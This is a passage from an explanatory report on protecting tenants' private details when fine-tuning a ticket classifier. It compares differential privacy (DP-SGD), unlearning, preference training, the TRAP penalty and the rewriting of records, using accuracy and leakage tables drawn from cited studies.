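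The early test by Dentan and colleagues is the closest counterpart for classifiers, but most of the roughly 735 tickets it would flag for the company would be false alarms. Deleting them all would remove a quarter of the data and lose many hard but useful tickets, probably including the one about the bird trapped in the atrium.

Staff could instead read 735 tickets, which would take a few days. They could correct wrong labels and blank out phone numbers and door codes while keeping the tickets. That would not help the partially sighted tenant who reported the broken corridor light, because the detail that identifies the tenant also makes the ticket urgent. The company can keep that ticket and accept that an outsider may detect it, or delete it and probably mark the next such request as routine.

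## How well do differential privacy and other changes to training work, and what do they cost?

Besides deduplicating and filtering the training data, a developer can change the training itself so that no single ticket can have much effect on the classifier. Differential privacy guarantees this mathematically, while unlearning, preference training and the other remedies come with no such guarantee.

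### What the guarantee covers

Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, use the standard definition. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one extra record, and any set $A$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in A] \le e^{\epsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in A] + \delta.$$

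For the company, a record is one ticket with its label. If $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ were both zero, adding a ticket would not change the probability of any outcome, and the classifier could learn nothing. With an $\epsilon$ of 1, one ticket can make an outcome up to 2.7 times as likely, and with an $\epsilon$ of 8, up to about 3,000 times. The small number $\delta$ allows for rare outcomes whose probability changes by more than this factor. Li and colleagues set $\delta$ to one divided by twice the number of training records.

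The definition directly limits membership inference. Let $A$ be all the classifiers that would lead an outsider to conclude that a ticket was in the training set. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\epsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta.$$

The limit holds for every attack, including those not yet invented. A similar argument limits Feldman's memorisation score. If $A$ is the set of classifiers that label the ticket correctly, the score is the difference between the two probabilities. The inequality also holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, and combining the two versions shows that the score is at most $(e^{\epsilon}-1)/(e^{\epsilon}+1)$ when $\delta$ is negligible.

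The table gives these limits for $\delta = 0.00001$. The figures in the third column leave out $\delta$ and apply when one candidate text in ten was in the training set.

| $\epsilon$ | Highest true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | Highest share of flagged texts that were in the training set | Highest memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.27% | 23% | 0.46 |
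| 3 | 2.0% | 69% | 0.91 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.999 |

If an insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that someone attended an addiction clinic, access to a model trained with differential privacy at $\epsilon = 1$ can raise that estimate to at most about 23%. At $\epsilon = 8$, the limit is about 99.7%.

### Copies multiply epsilon

The guarantee covers one record, but the tenant's complaint about the lift appears in three. To compare a classifier trained on all three copies with one trained on none, the company can remove the copies one at a time. Each removal contributes a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$ to the bound, so the factor for $k$ copies is $e^{k\epsilon}$, which is the same as multiplying $\epsilon$ by $k$. The allowance $\delta$ also grows, by a factor of $1 + e^{\epsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\epsilon}$.

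At an $\epsilon$ of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an outsider could therefore detect the three-copy complaint up to 2.0% of the time, compared with 0.27% for a single copy. At an $\epsilon$ of 3, the limit for three copies is the same as for an $\epsilon$ of 9, which gives no protection. Deduplication brings the limit back down to that for a single ticket. Differential privacy also protects tickets that occur only once, which deduplication doesn't, and still gives some protection when deduplication misses a paraphrase.

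The company could instead treat everything one tenant sent as a single record. Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, define the guarantee this way, for two datasets that differ in one user's data. The company would then have to limit each tenant's total effect on training. Szep and colleagues point out that even then, differential privacy hides who contributed a text but not whom the text is about. If ten tenants complain about the same caretaker by name, the classifier can learn the name from all ten.

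### Clipping, noise and accounting

Developers usually meet the definition with DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary gradient training. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of tickets, with each ticket equally likely to be in it.
2. Compute the gradient of each ticket separately, and shorten any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$ to exactly $C$.
3. Add up the shortened gradients, and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every weight's total.
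4. Divide by the batch size $B$ and update the weights as usual.

As a formula, with $g_i$ for the gradient of ticket $i$, the update uses

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i} g_i \cdot \min\!\Big(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\Big) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

Suppose $C$ is 1, a request for coffee beans has a gradient of length 0.5 and the lift complaint has one of length 20. Clipping reduces the complaint's effect on the weights from 40 times the request's to twice the request's, and the noise makes it difficult to tell whether the complaint had any effect at all. Li and colleagues got their best models with a $C$ so small that nearly every gradient was clipped, which means nearly every ticket has an equally large effect.

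Each training step reveals a little about the tickets in its batch, so the developer has to track the total. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest rule, which is to add up the $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ of all the steps. Over a thousand steps this sum greatly overstates the privacy loss, so developers use tighter methods. They choose $\epsilon$, $\delta$, the batch size and the number of steps first, and then calculate how much noise they need. The accounting method affects the reported $\epsilon$. Li and colleagues report an $\epsilon$ of 3 by one method and 2.41 by a more exact one for the same set of training runs on the SST-2 film reviews.

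After training, nothing anyone does with the classifier can weaken the guarantee unless they go back to the tickets. It holds even if a customer reattaches BERT's word-prediction head or searches for inputs that fit a label. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, not the web pages and books used in pretraining. Trial runs on the tickets to choose settings also add to the privacy loss, but developers often leave them out of the total.

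### Accuracy on classification tasks

For years this method seemed unsuitable for large models. It adds noise to the gradient for every weight, so the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. For an encoder with 110 million weights, and with $C$ and $\sigma$ both 1, the noise has a length of about 10,500, while the sum of 1,024 clipped gradients has a length of at most 1,024.

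In 2021, Li and colleagues and Yu and colleagues showed that pretrained models perform much better under differential privacy than this suggests. Both groups fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the same four tasks: the SST-2 film reviews, the MNLI sentence pairs, judging whether two questions mean the same (QQP), and judging whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI).

| Accuracy (%) | Not private (Yu and colleagues) | $\epsilon = 6.7$ (Yu and colleagues) | $\epsilon = 8$ (Li and colleagues) | $\epsilon = 3$ (Li and colleagues) |
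|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.2 | 87.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| SST-2 | 96.4 | 95.3 | 93.8 | 93.0 |
| QQP | 92.2 | 87.4 | 87.5 | 86.4 |
| QNLI | 94.7 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 90.8 |

In Yu and colleagues' results, differential privacy lowered accuracy by between one and five percentage points. That can be a large relative increase in mistakes, because the models made few to begin with. On QNLI, the error rate rose from 5.3% to 9.2%.

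Larger models lost less accuracy. On MNLI, differential privacy lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for RoBERTa-base and 2.4 for RoBERTa-large. Zheng and colleagues argue that noise spread across all the weights lowers accuracy and makes training unstable. Fine-tuning moves the weights mainly in a few directions, so their method finds those directions during a short private run and adds noise only there. They report accuracy close to that of non-private training.

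The classification head is hard to train privately because it starts from random weights and has to be learned from noisy updates. Li and colleagues avoided this by adding "It is" and a masked word after each review, then comparing the probabilities of "awesome" and "terrible" for the masked word. The encoder had already learned to predict masked words in pretraining. With an $\epsilon$ of 3, this raised RoBERTa-base's accuracy on SST-2 from 86.1% to 91.9%. *Automatic Clipping* (2022) raised it to 92.3% with a variant of clipping, compared with 94.5% without privacy.

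Recent work has lowered the amount of data needed more than it has raised the best accuracy. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, trained on only 1,024 records per task. They first make private synthetic data, use it to find which layers tolerate noise best, and then train only those. The RoBERTa-large results were:

| Accuracy (%) | $\epsilon = 1$ | $\epsilon = 5$ | $\epsilon = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
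| SST-2 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| SST-5 (reviews in five grades) | 48.3 | 51.4 | 51.6 |
| MNLI | 77.0 | 79.7 | 80.3 |

The gain over other private methods was small, about one point on average at an $\epsilon$ of 1. Accuracy on SST-2 hardly changes with $\epsilon$, presumably because a pretrained model needs few examples to recognise praise. Each run also began with 300 steps of non-private fine-tuning, presumably on the synthetic data, which may have taught the model much of the task. Sha and colleagues give no accuracy for fully non-private training on the same 1,024 records, so their figures do not show how much accuracy is lost by training privately.

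Larger models were still more accurate in these runs. On MNLI with an $\epsilon$ of 5, the method reached 59.8% accuracy with DistilRoBERTa, 72.0% with RoBERTa-base and 79.7% with RoBERTa-large. A company that uses a small encoder to save money would therefore lose more accuracy by training privately.

With the full SST-2 training set, *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (2026) reports private accuracy within four percentage points of the 94.3% reached without privacy. Its method fine-tunes adapters with DP-SGD, then trains a small classification head with a different private method. In most settings a head trained with DP-SGD did better, but the combined method was more accurate with about 10,000 training sentences. None of these 2026 figures exceeds the 95.3% that Yu and colleagues reached in 2021 on the whole dataset with an $\epsilon$ of 6.7.

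With only 3,000 tickets, the company needs more noise for the same $\epsilon$ than it would with a dataset the size of SST-2. A batch of 1,024 is about a third of the tickets but about 1.5% of SST-2, so each ticket enters a larger share of the steps. Smaller batches don't solve the problem, because the noise is then divided by a smaller batch size. Li and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of steps, larger batches almost always gave better results.

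### Computing costs

DP-SGD computes the length of each example's gradient, which ordinary training does not. Yu and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which private training took up to a hundred times as long as ordinary training. Li and colleagues cut most of the overhead with a technique that computes each gradient's length without storing the gradient. It uses almost the same memory as ordinary training and one extra backward pass per batch.

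The large batches still take a lot of compute. On one task, Szep and colleagues used batches of 8 for ordinary fine-tuning and 2,048 for private fine-tuning, with a learning rate 50 times higher. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that training a private text generator took about 24 hours on one A100 graphics card. Most companies can afford that, but searching for good settings requires multiple runs.

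### Measured leakage under a loose guarantee

Training with an $\epsilon$ of 8 or 10 guarantees very little privacy, yet the attacks that researchers have tried against models trained this way mostly fail. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned adapters for Llama 3.2 1B with an $\epsilon$ of 10, and every membership inference attack performed close to chance. Adapters reduce memorisation even without DP-SGD, so this result is not due to DP-SGD alone.

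This gap has two possible explanations. One is that the guarantee covers the worst possible ticket and the best possible attacker, so a real ticket may be much safer against a real attacker. The other is that the attacks so far are weak and someone will find a better one. A developer who relies on an $\epsilon$ of 8 is assuming the first explanation is right, which some experiments support. An $\epsilon$ of 1 gives a strong enough guarantee that the developer doesn't need this assumption.

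### Why rare examples lose most

A classifier cannot depend heavily on a ticket without revealing that the ticket was in its training set. This is a problem for the ticket about the bird trapped in the atrium, because it is the only one of its kind. If classifiers trained without that ticket label such tickets correctly 50% of the time, differential privacy limits classifiers trained with it to at most 82% at an $\epsilon$ of 1 and 55% at 0.1. In the earlier invented example, memorising labels like this one added 3.7 points of accuracy on new tickets. At an $\epsilon$ of 1, no differentially private method could keep more than about 2.3 of those points.

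At an $\epsilon$ of 3 the ceiling is 97.5%, so the definition of differential privacy causes almost none of the loss, which comes from how DP-SGD works. Hundreds of requests for coffee beans push the weights in the same direction, and their combined gradients stand out from the noise. The ticket about the bird has no similar tickets to add to its gradient, which is clipped to a length of at most $C$, while noise is added in every direction. Its gradient also tends to be long, because the classifier gets the ticket wrong, so clipping shortens it more.

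For small networks, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives that clipping removes more from the gradients of groups with longer gradients, that the network learns those groups' features less well, and that examples with rare features are misclassified most often.

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) found that DP-SGD lowered the accuracy of a tweet sentiment classifier more for people writing in African-American English than for others. In next-word prediction, accuracy fell more for users with larger vocabularies. Accuracy also tended to fall more for classes where it was already lower without privacy. These models predate the pretrained encoders in the table above, so the gap could be larger or smaller now.

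The clearest figures come from images. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that private training on handwritten digits, with one class made artificially rare, lowered accuracy by about 7 points on the common classes and 68 points on the rare one. On two datasets of personal records, however, the smaller group did not always lose more, and the paper concludes that group size is only one of several causes of the unequal loss. The company should measure accuracy separately for its unusual tickets, because an overall loss of two points could mean that the classifier now fails on most of them.

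### Four remedies on the same model

Szep and colleagues compared differential privacy with three other remedies on Llama 3.2 1B, a text generator. The other three all work on the model's word predictions:

- **Unlearning** starts from the finished model and trains it to give lower probabilities to listed names. Szep and colleagues listed 20% to 40% of the names and tested the model on others.
- **Regularisation** applies the same penalty during fine-tuning, alternating with the ordinary loss.
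- **Preference training** shows the finished model pairs of texts, one with personal details and one with the details masked, and trains it to prefer the masked one.

The classification task was the sorting of financial documents into 52 types. The table gives the number of personal details that each version of the model completed correctly from the 50 preceding tokens:

| | Accuracy (%) | Names | Street addresses | Email addresses |
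|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 12.1 | 3,402 | 577 | 2,176 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.2 | 3,601 | 990 | 2,695 |
| Differential privacy, $\epsilon = 6$ | 74.8 | 3,563 | 739 | 2,332 |
| Differential privacy, $\epsilon = 2$ | 66.2 | 3,304 | 706 | 2,281 |
| Unlearning | 76.2 | 2,717 or 4,031 | 457 | 2,088 |
| Regularisation | 81.1 | 3,297 | not given | not given |
| Preference training | 79.2 | 2,616 | 295 | 2,586 |

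Differential privacy with an $\epsilon$ of 6 removed about 60% of the increase in street addresses that fine-tuning had caused, and 70% of the increase in email addresses. It lowered accuracy by 12 points, a much larger drop than in the 2021 results. The documents have 52 labels, with an average of about 530 training examples each, so private training has a weaker signal per label than it would in a task with two labels.

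Unlearning and preference training pushed some counts well below those of the model before fine-tuning. These methods must have made the model less likely to write personal details at all, because reducing memorisation of the fine-tuning documents could not bring counts below those of a model that had not been trained on them. The result for unlearning is also uncertain, because the paper reports 2,717 names in one table and 4,031 in another, which is more than after ordinary fine-tuning. The row with the higher figure adds up to its printed total.

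The other two tasks required the model to write text. For the hospital follow-up plans, the researchers repeated the training with several random seeds. When the prompt included the first letter of the name, the model produced the right name 25 times before fine-tuning and 46 times on average after ordinary fine-tuning. The averages were 27 with differential privacy, 29 with unlearning and 31 with preference training. Differential privacy therefore removed nearly all of the increase from fine-tuning, although Szep and colleagues describe the reduction as only about 40%. Differential privacy also lowered the quality score of the plans from 0.719 to 0.701.

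Differential privacy lost this advantage in larger models. With eight billion parameters, the privately trained model's output contained 1,177 names from the records, compared with 18 after preference training. Combining the two methods on the small model brought little benefit.

The remaining task, extracting tumour details from pathology reports, had 2,041 training documents, which is close to the company's 3,000 tickets. Training with differential privacy at $\epsilon = 6$ lowered the F1 score from 0.86 to 0.55. Leakage was already near zero without any remedy, so the company would have given up that much performance for almost no reduction in leakage.

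### What unlearning leaves behind

Unlearning requires a list of what to forget, and details that are not on the list can survive. When Szep and colleagues applied unlearning to a fifth of the names in the discharge summaries, the share of distinct personal details they could extract fell only from 13.4% to 12.7%. The unlearned model produced slightly more names from the records than the ordinary one, with averages of 1,631 and 1,562 over several runs, though both figures varied widely between runs.

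A model may still store a name even if unlearning lowers the probability it assigns to that name. The better test is to compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the record, as in Feldman's definition, but Szep and colleagues did not do this.

A classifier with a two-label head predicts labels rather than words, so unlearning the lift complaint would mean lowering the probability of "urgent" for the complaint's text until it matched the probability from classifiers trained without it. The company would also have to unlearn all three copies together, without teaching the classifier that stuck lifts are routine.

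### Penalising only the unshared part

DP-SGD restrains every example in the same way, whether the model is learning a general rule from it or storing a detail. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues designed TRAP to separate the two. They split the training data in half and train a reference model on one half. They then train the final model on the other half, with a penalty whenever it gives a token more probability than the reference does:

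$$-\log p(x_t) + w \cdot \max\big(0,\; \log p(x_t) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t) - \tau\big).$$

Here $x_t$ is the token to predict, $\tau$ is the advantage over the reference model that the final model may have without penalty, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reference model can learn any pattern that both halves share, so the final model incurs little penalty for learning it too. A patient's diagnosis that occurs in only one half gives the final model an advantage that the penalty counteracts. With $w = 1$, the loss stops pushing the model to fit a token once its advantage exceeds $\tau$. With a larger $w$, training reduces the advantage.

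The penalty uses no labels for sensitive words. If the model stays within $\tau$ for each of the $L$ tokens in a phone number, it can make the whole number at most $e^{L\tau}$ times as probable as the reference does. Comparing the model with a frozen reference adds at most about a third to the computation of the main training run, not counting the computation needed to train the reference.

On student essays and medical cases, TRAP reduced memorisation to near the level of an untrained model, with little loss in predicting new text. DP-SGD reduced memorisation to a similar level but lost most of the gains from fine-tuning. Dropout, weight decay and most other standard measures against overfitting hardly reduced memorisation. In a mixture where 1% of the examples had random answers, TRAP protected those answers almost completely, with very little loss in performance.

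TRAP gives no formal guarantee, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who trains their own reference models. The final model also learns from only half the data. The researchers tested TRAP only on text generators, although their task of predicting a diagnosis from a medical case resembles classification.

Two problems would probably arise with the ticket classifier. First, if the company splits its tickets at random, the three lift complaints end up on the same side only a quarter of the time. Otherwise the reference has memorised the complaint too and the penalty does nothing, so the company has to remove duplicates before splitting. Second, the reference gives "urgent" 50% on the ticket about the bird, and the penalty discourages the classifier from going higher, although that label would help with the next trapped bird. Some memorised labels are useful in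 this way, whereas the random answers in the experiment were useless on new examples, so suppressing them did no harm.

### Removing or rewriting personal details

The company could also remove names and phone numbers from its tickets before training. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues compared this with private training on two text generators in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026). They made 5,000 synthetic patient records and planted 1 to 64 copies of each of 100 canary records, which ended in invented drug names such as "Mabsartinib". The table gives the average exposure of the drug names, where about 1.4 is chance and 12.6 is the maximum.

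| | Qwen3.5-4B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.49 | 1.39 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.22 | 10.98 |
| Names, addresses and numbers removed | 12.16 | 10.76 |
| Records paraphrased by GPT-5.5 | 6.86 | 4.46 |
| Records rewritten by GPT-5.5, rare details replaced | 2.21 | 1.71 |
| Records rewritten by Qwen3.5-4B, rare details replaced | 6.94 | 4.03 |
| Differential privacy, $\epsilon = 8$ | 1.74 | 1.56 |

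Removing identifiers did almost nothing, because the filter left in the drug name, which is not an identifier. The test was designed to expose this weakness, and it does not show that filtering fails to protect the names and numbers it does remove. The tickets have the same weakness, since a filter would delete the tenant's phone number but leave "since the Tuesday inspection", which is enough for anyone who knows the building to identify the complaint.

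Differential privacy protected the drug names best. Even a name with 64 copies stayed as improbable as it was without fine-tuning, although the formal guarantee for 64 copies, an $\epsilon$ of 512, is worthless. Differential privacy also worsened predictions on new records more than most other methods did.

Rewriting with an instruction to replace rare details came close to the same protection with smaller drawbacks. It does not guarantee protection, and 5% of the invented drug names still ranked first among 6,301 candidates in the smaller model. The best results also depended on GPT-5.5, which runs on OpenAI's servers, so the company would have to send its tenants' complaints to OpenAI. The smaller Qwen model, which the company could run itself, left much more exposed.

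Zhao and colleagues did not test classifiers, where rewriting can also make a label wrong. If the rewriting model replaces "partially sighted" in the ticket about the corridor light with a more common phrase, the label "urgent" no longer fits. The classifier would then learn that ordinary requests about broken lights are urgent.
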